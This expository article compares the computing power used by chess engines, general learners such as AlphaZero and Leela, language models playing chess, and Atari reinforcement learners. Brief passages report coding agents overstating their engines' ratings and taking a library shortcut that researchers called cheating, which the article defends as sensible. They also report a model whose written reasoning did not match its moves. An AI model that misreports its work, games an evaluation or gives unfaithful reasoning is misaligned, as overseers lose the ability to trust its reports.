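Headlines such as GRYOnline.pl's *30-letni Pentium Pro dzięki nowemu oprogramowaniu mógłby dziś rozgromić Kasparowa i Carlsena* reported that the old computer could rout Kasparov and the later champion Magnus Carlsen. Notarianni (2026) points out in *Con l'AI un Pentium del 1996 potrebbe battere Kasparov a scacchi* that the comparison is hypothetical because the engine has not played Kasparov. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) also warns that engine and human ratings are not directly comparable.

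People also play differently from rival engines. Hsu recalls that in 1984 the program Cray Blitz lost 4–0 to David Levy, a player of comparable strength who knew how to exploit its weaknesses. Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player, lost to a PC program in fast games but beat it at tournament speed. A narrow lead over Kasparov's rating, like the one Stockfish 8 has just above 68 MIPS, is therefore weak evidence that the program would win a match. The lead of more than 300 points on the Pentium Pro leaves much more room for error.

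Matches between versions of the same program exaggerate gaps in strength. Stockfish 13 was 631 points better than Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests, but only 379 points better on a list that included many other engines. Hippke's table also relies on Stockfish playing itself at each step. If those matches exaggerated the gaps equally, the fall from 3302 to 2802 should be about 300 points instead of 500, and Stockfish 8 would match Kasparov on an even slower computer. Nobody has checked whether such matches exaggerate the effect of speed as much as they exaggerate the differences between versions.

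The tests also differed in memory. A chess program stores positions it has already examined in a hash table to reuse the results. Hippke's 2020 test left this table at 1 GB, far more memory than a 486 had. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish wiki, gives a loss of about 95 points with a table of only 1 MB.

The real effect on a 486 is probably smaller, because a slow computer examines fewer positions and has fewer to store. The Stockfish FAQ recommends 16 MB for games of about ten seconds a side. At that pace, a modern processor examines a few hundred thousand positions a move, more than the 83,000 that Stockfish 8 needs to match Kasparov. Carlini's experiment avoids the problem because the Pentium Pro has 64 MB.

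The advantage of modern software also shrinks on very slow machines. Hippke found that Stockfish 8's lead over the programs of the day was smaller on 386 computers than on later ones. Stockfish 8 plays only at the level of a good club player when it searches 4,300 nodes a move. Programs built around large neural networks, such as Leela Chess Zero, lose even more strength on slow processors.

All these figures cover only the computing power needed to run the engines, which modern programmers developed on modern computers. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by playing thousands of fast games on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. A computer that needs 180 seconds to examine 83,000 nodes would take more than four and a half years to play 10,000 games of 40 moves a side at 83,000 nodes per move. A desktop processor from 2021, examining 71 million nodes a second, could play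 the same games in about 15 minutes.

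## General learners against specialised chess engines

Stockfish's developers use volunteers' computers to test people's ideas about chess. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero, a program that used no such ideas and taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules of each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Comparing AlphaZero and later learners with Stockfish gives an estimate of the generality factor.

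### How the programs choose a move

Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero played, scores positions with hand-written rules and searches ahead in the same way as Deep Blue. Much of its efficiency comes from rules for cutting the search short. One rule tests what would happen if a player passed. If the position is still good after the opponent's free turn, some real move is almost certainly good too, so the program stops searching there.

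AlphaZero has none of these rules. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability *p* for every move and a value *v* between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The program uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search, the method that MC-AIXI-CTW used for its small games. Each simulation starts at the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest

*Q* + *c* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

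Here *Q* is the average value the search has found so far for the move, *n* is the number of times it has tried the move, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 1.5. A move with *Q* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.5 that the search has tried 80 times scores 0.19. A move with *Q* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.2 that it has tried only nine times scores 0.35, so the search tries the second move next, although the first has the higher average value so far.

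When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program adds the result to the averages of all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Silver and colleagues think averaging suits a neural network, whose evaluations are sometimes badly wrong. Averaging over a large part of the tree tends to cancel errors out, while a search that always takes the best score passes the largest error up to the top.

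The network starts with random parameters and learns from games the program plays against itself. For each position, training adjusts the parameters to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The final result of the game is *z*, and π is the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The search usually plays better than the network does alone, so the network is always learning from a slightly stronger player.

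Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Volunteers have kept improving it since 2018, while DeepMind never released its own program.

DeepMind built some knowledge of each game into AlphaZero: the rules, a network with the same grid structure as the board, and a level of training randomness based on the typical number of legal moves. It also trained a separate network for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, the chess network cannot play Go well. The computing requirements below are therefore for a chess specialist produced by a general method.

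### The 2017 match

DeepMind trained AlphaZero at chess for nine hours, using 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play 44 million training games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, put one pass through AlphaZero's network at 1.77 billion operations. The size of the network suggests that they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Makers of graphics cards count them as two, which gives 3.5 × 10⁹ FLOP per position. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations a move in 40 milliseconds. If each chip played its own games, 5,000 of them made about 4 billion moves in nine hours, and the total comes to

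4 × 10⁹ moves × 800 positions × 3.5 × 10⁹ FLOP ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.

An RTX 4090 would need more than four years to train AlphaZero at its ordinary peak rate, or nearly seven months at its peak rate for 8-bit numbers, the format that AlphaZero's TPUs were built for. DeepMind needed a data centre mainly because it wanted the result the same day. Later programs such as KataGo learned Go with much less computation.

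In the match, each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs and examined 80,000 positions a second. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads and examined 70 million positions a second, 875 times as many.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said that the result meant little because the time controls and settings were so odd. Stockfish normally varies how long it spends on each move, but here it had a fixed minute per move. Its hash table of stored positions was only 1 GB, enough for about 100 million positions, which 64 threads could have filled in a second and a half. The version was also a year old and played without its usual library of openings.

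DeepMind answered most of these complaints in 2018. AlphaZero won a second match of 1,000 games, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. This time Stockfish had 32 GB for its hash table and three hours per game, which it could divide freely between moves. AlphaZero also came out ahead with only a tenth of Stockfish's time. The complaints about settings were fair, but they do not explain the result. The complaint about hardware is harder to settle because the two programs ran on different kinds of chip.

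In a minute, AlphaZero examined 4.8 million positions at 3.5 × 10⁹ FLOP each, or 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in total. Stockfish examined 4.2 billion positions, which takes 9 × 10¹³ instructions at a 2017 Ryzen processor's rate of 47 positions per million instructions. AlphaZero therefore used about 190 times as many operations as Stockfish, but it was the stronger player. With a tenth of Stockfish's time, it used about 19 times as many operations and still won. In 2018, a general learner therefore probably needed less than 20 times as many operations as a specialised engine to match it at the top level of chess.

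### What counts as equal hardware

Machines that draw the same power can differ greatly in how many operations they do per second. Google rated the first TPU at 75 watts, so AlphaZero's four could draw 300 watts, roughly the same as two server processors of the time, which together ran about 64 threads. But the four TPUs could do some 70 times as many 8-bit operations a second, because a chip that only multiplies blocks of numbers needs much less circuitry for each multiplication. AlphaZero's machine also had ordinary processors to manage the search, so its total power draw was somewhat higher. Comparing the machines at equal price or equal chip area would give different results again.

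Neither Stockfish nor Leela can easily move to the other's hardware, because Stockfish's branching search suits a central processor and Leela's large network suits a graphics card. Leela's testers instead adopted the Leela ratio, which equals 1 when Stockfish examines 875 positions for each one Leela examines, the same proportion as in the 2017 match between Stockfish and AlphaZero. The ratio no longer means much because Leela's networks have grown, and evaluating one position now takes Leela several times as much computation as it took AlphaZero.

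Hippke, who slowed Stockfish 8 to the speed of old computers, compared Stockfish with Leela on the same kind of machine. He found that Leela needs about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach 3000 Elo on a Pentium-class computer. This is the lowest estimate of how much more computation a general learner needs for chess, and it can hold only for a small network. A 200 MHz Pentium does at most one floating-point operation per clock cycle, or 3.6 × 10¹⁰ in a three-minute move, which is enough for a network of AlphaZero's size to evaluate only ten positions.

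Monroe and Chalmers trained a small network, with 6 million parameters, that plays considerably better than AlphaZero's full-size network when neither searches. It takes 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP per position, so the same Pentium could evaluate up to 84 positions in three minutes. Hippke's factor of two is therefore believable, though it rests on one person's tests.

Stockfish is ahead of Leela on modern machines. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) quotes a rating list from 19 April 2026 in which Stockfish is rated 3652 and Leela 3444. The 208-point gap means an expected score of 77 per cent for Stockfish. The compilers of such a list have to choose a processor for Stockfish and a graphics card for Leela, and a faster card would narrow the gap.

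In recent finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), Stockfish has run on server processors and Leela on eight graphics cards. Eight cards like the RTX 4090 can together do 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers, while a hundred processor cores execute very roughly 10¹² instructions a second. Stockfish has still won year after year.

Leela has done better in TCEC's shorter events. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC Cup 11 and won the Swiss 6 and Swiss 7 tournaments, which had about 40 entrants each. Leela was using the paper's new network, which treats each square of the board as a unit and learns how squares relate in chess, for example along a bishop's diagonal. In 2,000-game tests at three speeds, Leela was more than 100 Elo points stronger with this network than with an older one of about the same size.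 Part of Leela's recent progress has therefore come from fitting the network to chess, which makes Leela a little less general than AlphaZero was.

Stockfish also became more like its rival in September 2020, when version 12 added a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. The network had about 10 million parameters, nearly all in its first layer. A move changes only two or three pieces, so the program updates the first layer's previous result with about a thousand additions instead of recalculating it. The remaining layers take some 17,000 multiplications. The whole evaluation takes around 36,000 operations, about 100,000 times fewer than a pass through AlphaZero's network.

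*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stockfish 16's network learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish that used human rules. Since 2021 the developers have also trained their networks on positions evaluated by Leela, a general learner. The strongest specialised engine therefore now combines a hand-built search with a learned evaluation that comes partly from a general learner. This makes Stockfish 8 the better choice for comparing the computing power needed by learning with that needed by hand-written rules, and the modern version better for measuring how far a general method is behind the best program available.

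### Chess without search

A network that chooses moves without searching ahead needs far less computation than one that examines thousands of positions. To test how well this works, Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor core 8,864 days. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the scores. The networks received the position as a line of text and predicted which of 128 ranges the chance of winning fell into. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

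The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated about 2730. It could not have done this by memorising games, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. People there rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings are only loosely connected. Programs also exploit small tactical errors and play on in positions where a person would resign. The higher rating is the relevant one for comparison with human performance, but it applies to games in which people have only a few minutes.

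Later networks play as well with much less computation. In the table, a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, which doubles the published figures. The ratings come from separate tournaments, but all of them fix the 270-million-parameter network's rating at 2299.

| Network | Parameters | How it chooses | Elo rating | FLOP per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, small | 9 million | scores every move | 2025 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |
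| Ruoss and colleagues, large | 270 million | scores every move | 2299 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Monroe and Chalmers, small | 6 million | one pass | 2105 | 4.3 × 10⁸ |
| Monroe and Chalmers, large | 243 million | one pass | 2347 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Monroe and colleagues | 191 million | one pass | 2374 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Monroe and colleagues | 191 million | scores every move | 2466 | 3.0 × 10¹¹ |

Between 2024 and 2026, the computation needed for a rating of about 2300 fell by a factor of more than 50. Most of the reduction comes from running the network once instead of once per legal move. The rest comes from treating squares as units and from better ways of describing where they are. The published figures assume 20 legal moves, but Ruoss and colleagues counted about 30, which would increase the computation for their own network by half.

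The smallest of the newer networks would run on a 1990s computer. It needs 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP per move, which would take a 200 MHz Pentium at least two seconds, and its 6 million parameters would fit easily in 64 MB of memory. Nobody seems to have run it on such a machine, and its rating against human players is unknown.

All these networks learned from strong engines. The later networks trained on games that Leela had played with search, while Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on Stockfish's scores. Their networks could not fully match Stockfish, which was rated 2711 in the same tournament with 50 milliseconds per legal move. Search still adds a great deal to networks of this kind. It raised AlphaZero's rating from 1777, when it played the move its network ranked highest, to 2470 with 400 simulations, and raised Leela's from 2292 to 2858.

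### Language models at the board

A language model is much closer to a general-purpose learner, since the same network also writes letters and computer programs. It learned chess mostly as a by-product of learning to predict text. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, plays at a rating of around 1700 when it continues the written record of a game, and Ruoss and colleagues measured 1755 against other programs. Many newer models played worse for years afterwards.

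In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT play *Video Chess*, a 1979 game for the Atari 2600. The console has a processor running at 1.2 million cycles a second and 128 bytes of working memory. Caruso reported that ChatGPT lost on the beginner level after confusing rooks with bishops and repeatedly losing track of the pieces. This was one informal game against an emulated console, and a chat model without extended reasoning does not represent the best language models of the time, but its errors were typical. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moves at random and found that many could not reliably finish a game, let alone win.

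That August, Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle opened Game Arena, where language models play each other. According to Chessdom, the models received only text, with no chess software and no check that a move was legal, and each pair played more than 40 matches. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the table by February 2026, and says that the models' written reasoning shows strategic thinking about, for example, king safety. That written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model picks its move, because when Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to name the best move directly, further training made it stronger at chess, but the reasoning it wrote often did not fit the move it played.

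Liu, He and colleagues (*ChessArena*, 2025) ran more than 800 games with 13 models and published the results at the Association for Computational Linguistics' conference in July 2026. No model could beat Maia-1100, a small network that imitates an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 1600. Several finished below a player that chose its moves at random, mostly because they forfeited games by breaking the rules or not following the required format.

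The models in that study date from 2025, and its conclusion is out of date. By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was rated about 2240 on a scale matched to Lichess's ratings for slow games. That is roughly 2130 in tournament terms, the level of a strong club player. On the same scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was rated about 2000, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 1870, and Maia-1100 about 1630. Carbon's rating comes from only 13 games and could be 200 points too high or too low, but its true rating is very unlikely to be below Maia's.

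### Why ratings for one model differ by 1,000 points

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) measured the chess rating of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, the level of a strong club player. *ChessBench* (2026), which Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote to summarise another benchmark, gives the same model a rating of 1149, the level of a beginner.

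Benchmarks disagree partly because they anchor their rating scales at different points. In *ChessArena* every player starts at 1500, and the random player ended at 1524. Other testers fix the random player at 400, the lowest rating Lichess allows. That choice alone can move a weak model's rating by more than 1,000 points. The two scales agree much better for stronger players. On one, o3 is rated 272 points below Maia-1100, and on the other, 294 points below. A language model's chess rating is therefore easiest to interpret as a distance from an opponent whose strength against people is known.

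The treatment of illegal moves matters nearly as much. Suppose 99 per cent of a model's moves are legal. If the first illegal move loses the game, the model has a 67 per cent chance of getting through 40 moves without forfeiting. If it may try again once after an error, and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, the chance rises to 99.6 per cent. Some testers also give the model a list of the legal moves. According to *ChessBench*, this raised the share of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent for one version of Claude Opus. The summary's figures fit two explanations equally well. Language models may lack an adequate internal picture of the board, as the summary concludes, or they may represent roughly where the pieces are and make mistakes in working out the legal moves.

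Other differences are smaller. A model plays much better when it can reason at length than when its reasoning is kept to a low limit. Games are expensive to run, so testers play few of them, and a rating based on 32 games is uncertain by about 120 points either way, even when the opponents are well matched. Bhaskar and colleagues rated OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071, while other testers who also used a Lichess scale rated it under 1600, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

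### A language model with a chess network inside

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University wanted a program that plays chess well and can explain its moves. Their model, Queen, has 4 billion parameters and combines SmolLM3, an ordinary small language model, with one of Leela's networks. The Leela network processes the position, and extra layers pass its intermediate results to the language model. The researchers first trained only these connecting layers, on questions such as which pieces stand on a given file or which could give check after a series of moves.

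The combined model, Queen, then improved itself over seven rounds. It explained a position and the positions that followed its three most promising moves. A second language model merged these explanations into a better one, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish checked the moves and supplied a good one when all three were mistakes. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster rating of 2730 on Lichess.

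Without the Leela network, the same language model lost all 32 of its games, even though it received a complete list of the pieces and was trained on the same questions. On tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a mistake 10 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues made this comparison only at the first stage, when the full model was rated 1782, so it is unknown how strong the language model alone would have become after seven rounds of training. The full model also did badly when trained without the questions, so it needed both the questions and the chess network.

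Queen doesn't just repeat Leela's choice. In positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a different one 54 per cent of the time, though this is a lenient test because any of those moves would do. Queen is best seen as a general model that relies on a specialist to read the board, so its rating is weak evidence of what a small language model can learn by itself.

### Operations per move

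Comparing Stockfish with each general learner requires knowing how much computation Stockfish uses at that learner's level of play. In Hippke's runs, Stockfish 8 reached 2500, the rating usually needed for the grandmaster title, at about 20,000 positions a move. Each position takes between 21,000 instructions on a modern processor and 50,000 on an old Pentium, so Stockfish needs between 4 × 10⁸ and 10⁹ instructions a move to play at grandmaster level.

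The tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues allows a direct comparison between Leela with search and Stockfish 16. Leela's network in the tournament had 15 blocks of two layers with 768 filters each, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per position. With 400 positions a move, Leela used 8 × 10¹² FLOP and rated 2858. Stockfish 16 rated 2935 with 1.5 seconds of one processor's time, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ instructions. The ratio of Leela's FLOP to Stockfish's instructions is slightly over 500. This is far above the 19 for AlphaZero, largely because Stockfish improved so much between versions 8 and 16, and partly because one modern instruction can work on many small numbers at once.

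The language model is Qwen3-8B, whose 8 billion parameters anyone can download. Like GPT-3, it uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. Liu and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens a move, which sets a ceiling of

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 4,096 ≈ 6.6 × 10¹³ FLOP.

In its ordinary form, the model did worse than the random player. After special training on chess, it reached 1776 on the paper's scale, 444 points below Maia-1100. Stockfish 8 is much stronger than the trained model even when it searches only 4,300 positions a move, the slowest setting Hippke tested, which takes 0.9 to 2.2 × 10⁸ instructions.

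| Learner | Strength | FLOP per move | Multiple of Stockfish's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero at a tenth of Stockfish's time | above Stockfish 8 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 19 |
| Leela, 400 positions | slightly below Stockfish 16 | 8 × 10¹² | 500 |
| Monroe and colleagues' network, one pass | probably grandmaster in fast games | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 15 to 40 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' large network | grandmaster in fast games | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 900 to 2,000 |
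| Queen, if it writes 500 tokens | near the median grandmaster in fast games | 4 × 10¹² | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Qwen3-8B after chess training | well below an average amateur | up to 6.6 × 10¹³ | up to 300,000 to 700,000 |

A program that learned only chess therefore uses roughly ten to a few thousand times as many operations as Stockfish. Hippke's factor of two, for small networks on slow machines, is an outlier. A small language model uses hundreds of thousands of times as many operations as Stockfish and plays badly. The last row is the least certain. Qwen3-8B may use far fewer than 4,096 tokens, which would lower the ratio, but Stockfish would need fewer than 4,300 positions to play as weakly, which would raise it. In the rows for fast games, the match between Lichess and tournament ratings is also only approximate.

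On a gaming PC from 2022, the learned player is faster than Stockfish 8 at grandmaster level, even though it needs more operations, because a graphics card does arithmetic so quickly. An RTX 4090 would take well under a millisecond to run one pass through the network of Monroe and colleagues, including the time to read the parameters from memory. Stockfish 8 needs 20 milliseconds to reach grandmaster level on a processor core that examines a million positions a second.

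The multiple for the language model also overstates how much extra computation generality requires, because nearly all of the model's 8 billion parameters hold knowledge unrelated to chess, and it runs every one of them for every word it writes. A fairer comparison would set one language model against a collection of specialised programs, one for each task it can do, although nobody has written such a program for most of those tasks. The model's breadth accounts for the extra computation but not for its poor play, since even with all that computation available it loses to a small network that imitates amateurs.

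A capable language model can also avoid most of the computation by writing a chess engine. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Mathieu Acher and Jean-Marc Jézéquel asked agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to build chess programs without giving them any chess knowledge. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 languages. The best, in mainstream languages such as C and Rust, reached a rating of about 2100, and a first version in such a language usually cost between $2 and $30. The agents overestimated their engines' ratings by 200 to 1,100 points, so they tended to stop working on them too early. In Carlini's experiment, language models directed by an expert wrote the code that brought a 1995 processor to about 3180.

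The language model only has to write such an engine once. If writing it takes 10 million tokens, that equals about 2,400 moves at 4,096 tokens each, or 60 games. Every later move needs only the computing power to run the engine, which a home computer can easily supply. A few of Acher and Jézéquel's agents used even less computation by calling an existing chess library. Acher and Jézéquel counted this as cheating, but it would be sensible for a general system whose only aim was to play well.

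## Learning a game or puzzle from scratch on one computer

An RTX 4090 running at its ordinary peak rate would need more than four years to complete AlphaZero's chess training. Many video games, small board games and puzzles take far less computation to learn, so a single machine can do all the learning as well as the playing. Most of the measurements come from Atari 2600 games.

### Learning Atari games from the screen

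In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of from correct answers. An Atari learner receives the picture on the screen and the score, and nobody tells it the rules. A common method, Q-learning, trains a network to predict the total future reward *Q* for each joystick action. If action *a* in situation *s* earns a reward *r* and leads to situation *s*′, training moves the prediction *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

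*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum is over the next action *a*′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the network predicts 5 for firing, firing earns 1 point, and the best prediction for the next situation is 6. With γ at 0.99 the target is 6.94, so training raises the prediction. Over millions of steps, the value of a reward spreads back to the earlier actions that led to it.

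Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another, so researchers compare each score with those of a human tester and a player that moves at random:

normalised score = (learner − random) / (tester − random).

The human and random scores are fixed values from early research at DeepMind. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for 26 games. In *Breakout*, random play scores 1.7 and the human tester scored 30.5, so a learner that scores 414 has a normalised score of 1,432 per cent. The human standard is modest because the tester, though a professional, had only about two hours of practice at each game. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some learners average more than 10,000 per cent and are still well behind human world records.

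### From years of play to two hours

DeepMind's DQN, published in 2015, was the first learner to reach human level in many of the games. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, or 925 hours of play at normal speed. Like most later learners, it chose an action every four frames, so it made 50 million decisions per game.

DQN scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player may need hundreds of correct actions to earn the first points. A learner that only repeats what has worked will rarely find such a reward. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Its learner trained 32 ways of playing, ranging from heavy exploration to pursuing only the score, and a controller chose between them. It was the first to beat the human tester in all 57 games of the standard set.

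Agent57 passed the human tester in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but *Skiing* took 78 billion, or 41 years of play. The player gets no reward until the end of the run, when each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, so it is hard to tell which early mistake mattered. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) later beat the tester in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or 75 days of play.

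Other researchers fixed the amount of experience and tried to raise the score. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 400,000 frames of each of 26 games, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts at 1.85 hours, about as long as the tester practised. EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, was the first learner to reach a median above 100 per cent under this limit. Its median was 109 per cent after seven hours of training on four graphics cards. EfficientZero learns to predict the results of its actions, then uses a search like AlphaZero's to examine 50 predicted continuations before each action. It also learned three simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pole and balancing it.

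In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues got a similar result without any search. Their learner, BBF, needed ten hours on one processor core and half of an A100, a data-centre graphics card. They point out that EfficientZero used about 512 processor cores as well as its four graphics cards. BBF's median score was 92 per cent, and its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of its scores, was 104.5 per cent.

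The tester began the two hours of practice with an advantage, already knowing what a ladder, a key or a falling rock was likely to do. The networks had to learn this from the screen. A learner that matches the tester within two hours therefore learns more in that time than the tester did, at least in the games where it succeeds.

### What one desktop can do

Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) designed BTR, the learner in *Beyond The Rainbow*, to get strong results without a data centre. It adds six known improvements to Rainbow, a 2017 successor to DQN. On a desktop with an RTX 4090 and 64 GB of memory, BTR trains on 200 million frames in 11.5 hours. It equalled or beat the tester in 52 of 60 games, with an interquartile mean of about 740 per cent.

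The same training was slower on data-centre machines, taking 22 hours with an A100 and 15 hours with the newer H100. The main bottleneck was running the games, which depends on the central processor, and desktop processors were better suited to that. An older desktop with an RTX 3070 and a processor from 2019 took 52 hours.

BTR also learned parts of three games for the Nintendo Wii, a 2006 console with three-dimensional graphics. It ran on a desktop and completed the last level of *Super Mario Galaxy*, consistently won on a notoriously difficult track in *Mario Kart Wii*, and defeated every opponent in a mode of *Mortal Kombat*. For these games, Clark and colleagues changed only the picture size and the number of games running at once.

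Higher scores take more computing time. DreamerV3, a 2023 learner that builds a model of each game and practises inside it, has an interquartile mean of 960 per cent, but it takes 7.7 days on an A100, compared with 0.9 days for BTR. A simple learner called PQN is faster, processing 400 million frames in two hours on an A100. When both PQN and BTR received a signal for each lost life, PQN scored 386 per cent on five games, while BTR scored 1,218 per cent with half the frames.

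Faster emulators remove much of the delay in running the games. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation* (Dalton, Frosio and Garland, 2019) reports running up to 155 million frames an hour on one graphics card. *PufferLib* (2024), which describes free software for connecting learning algorithms to games, reports up to 25,600 steps of *Breakout* a second on a desktop and 3,000 on a laptop. If each step covers four frames, the desktop could run BTR's 50 million steps in 33 minutes and the laptop in 4.6 hours, not counting the time spent learning.

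| Learner | Frames per game | Play at normal speed | Hardware and time per game | Median score | Games at or above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 39 days | one graphics card, more than a week | 96% | 22 of 60 |
| Agent57 (2020) | up to 78 billion | up to 41 years | many processes feeding one learner | 1,933% | 57 of 57 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 400,000 | 1.85 hours | four graphics cards, 7 hours | 109% | 14 of 26 |
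| BBF (2023) | 400,000 | 1.85 hours | half an A100, 10 hours | 92% | 12 of 26 |
| BTR (2024) | 200 million | 39 days | desktop with RTX 4090, 11.5 hours | 469% | 52 of 60 |

The medians cover different sets of games, and DQN's is for the easier 26. The medians for Agent57 and BTR also use the best score reached at any point in training, which raises both.

Progress under the two-hour limit has been slower since 2023. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their predictions. This raised the interquartile mean from 84 to 96 per cent but took eight times as much computing time. A single network of about the same total size took 14 times as long and scored 72 per cent.

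Feigenbaum and colleagues saved time by making a quarter as many training updates as Schwarzer and colleagues used for their best result. Quadrupling the updates takes about four times as much computing, and the original BBF scored 104.5 per cent that way, so this looks like the better use of extra computing power. But the two experiments were separate, and their starting points may differ. *NASDAQ* (2026), named after its own learning method, shows that learning algorithms still fall far short of human scores in some games. In *Alien*, the best of its five learners scored 1,183 after two hours of play, against the human tester's 7,128.

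### The same computation, spent differently

BTR and BBF sit at opposite ends of the trade between experience and computation, and the sizes of their layers allow an estimate of the FLOP each one uses. BTR's network has only 2.9 million parameters, but it applies the same image filters at every point of the picture, so one pass takes about 4.5 × 10⁸ FLOP. Training made 781,000 updates with 256 examples each, or 200 million examples. Learning from an example costs about three passes, and calculating the target takes another two:

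200 million examples × 5 passes × 4.5 × 10⁸ FLOP ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

BBF's image filters have the same design but are twice as wide, which makes a pass about four times as expensive. It made 800,000 updates with 32 examples each, or 25.6 million examples. Each one costs roughly ten passes, because BBF also learns to predict how its own network will represent the next few frames:

25.6 million examples × 10 passes × 1.7 × 10⁹ FLOP ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

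The totals are nearly equal, although BBF trained on 500 times fewer frames. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. An RTX 4090 running at its peak rate would take about an hour and a half for each. The same method gives only 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for DQN's training, because its network was much smaller.

BBF spends nearly 500 times as much computation on each frame, mainly because it reuses its experience. It trains on each step of play about 256 times on average, while BTR uses each step about four times. Heavy reuse can make a network fit too closely to the little it has seen, so BBF partly resets its network every 40,000 updates and learns again from the stored frames. EfficientZero instead spends its extra computation searching through imagined continuations and repeating the search on old positions as its network improves.

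Someone with a desktop and a fast emulator has little reason to limit how many frames the algorithm learns from. A robot can't gather experience faster than real time, so its owner may prefer to use more computation on each frame.

Byrnes estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, which implies that the tester's brain performed about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in two hours of practice, close to the figure for BBF. This is weak evidence that BBF learns as efficiently as a person, because the estimate for the brain is very uncertain and the tester could also draw on decades of earlier learning.

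### Games that the averages hide

A median above 100 per cent means only that the learner beat the tester in about half of the games. The median would be the same if the learner had scored zero in all the others. EfficientZero's median was 109 per cent, but it lost to the tester in 12 of 26 games. In *Private Eye*, EfficientZero scored 97 points and BBF scored 41, while the tester scored 69,571.

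MuZero, the DeepMind learner on which EfficientZero builds, is a more extreme case. It had the highest median of the learners that Badia and colleagues compared, at 2,382 per cent, but it beat the tester in only 51 of 57 games and did no better than random play in *Venture*. They prefer to cap each score at 100 per cent before averaging, so that success in one game can't make up for failure in another. By that measure, MuZero comes last, with 90 per cent.

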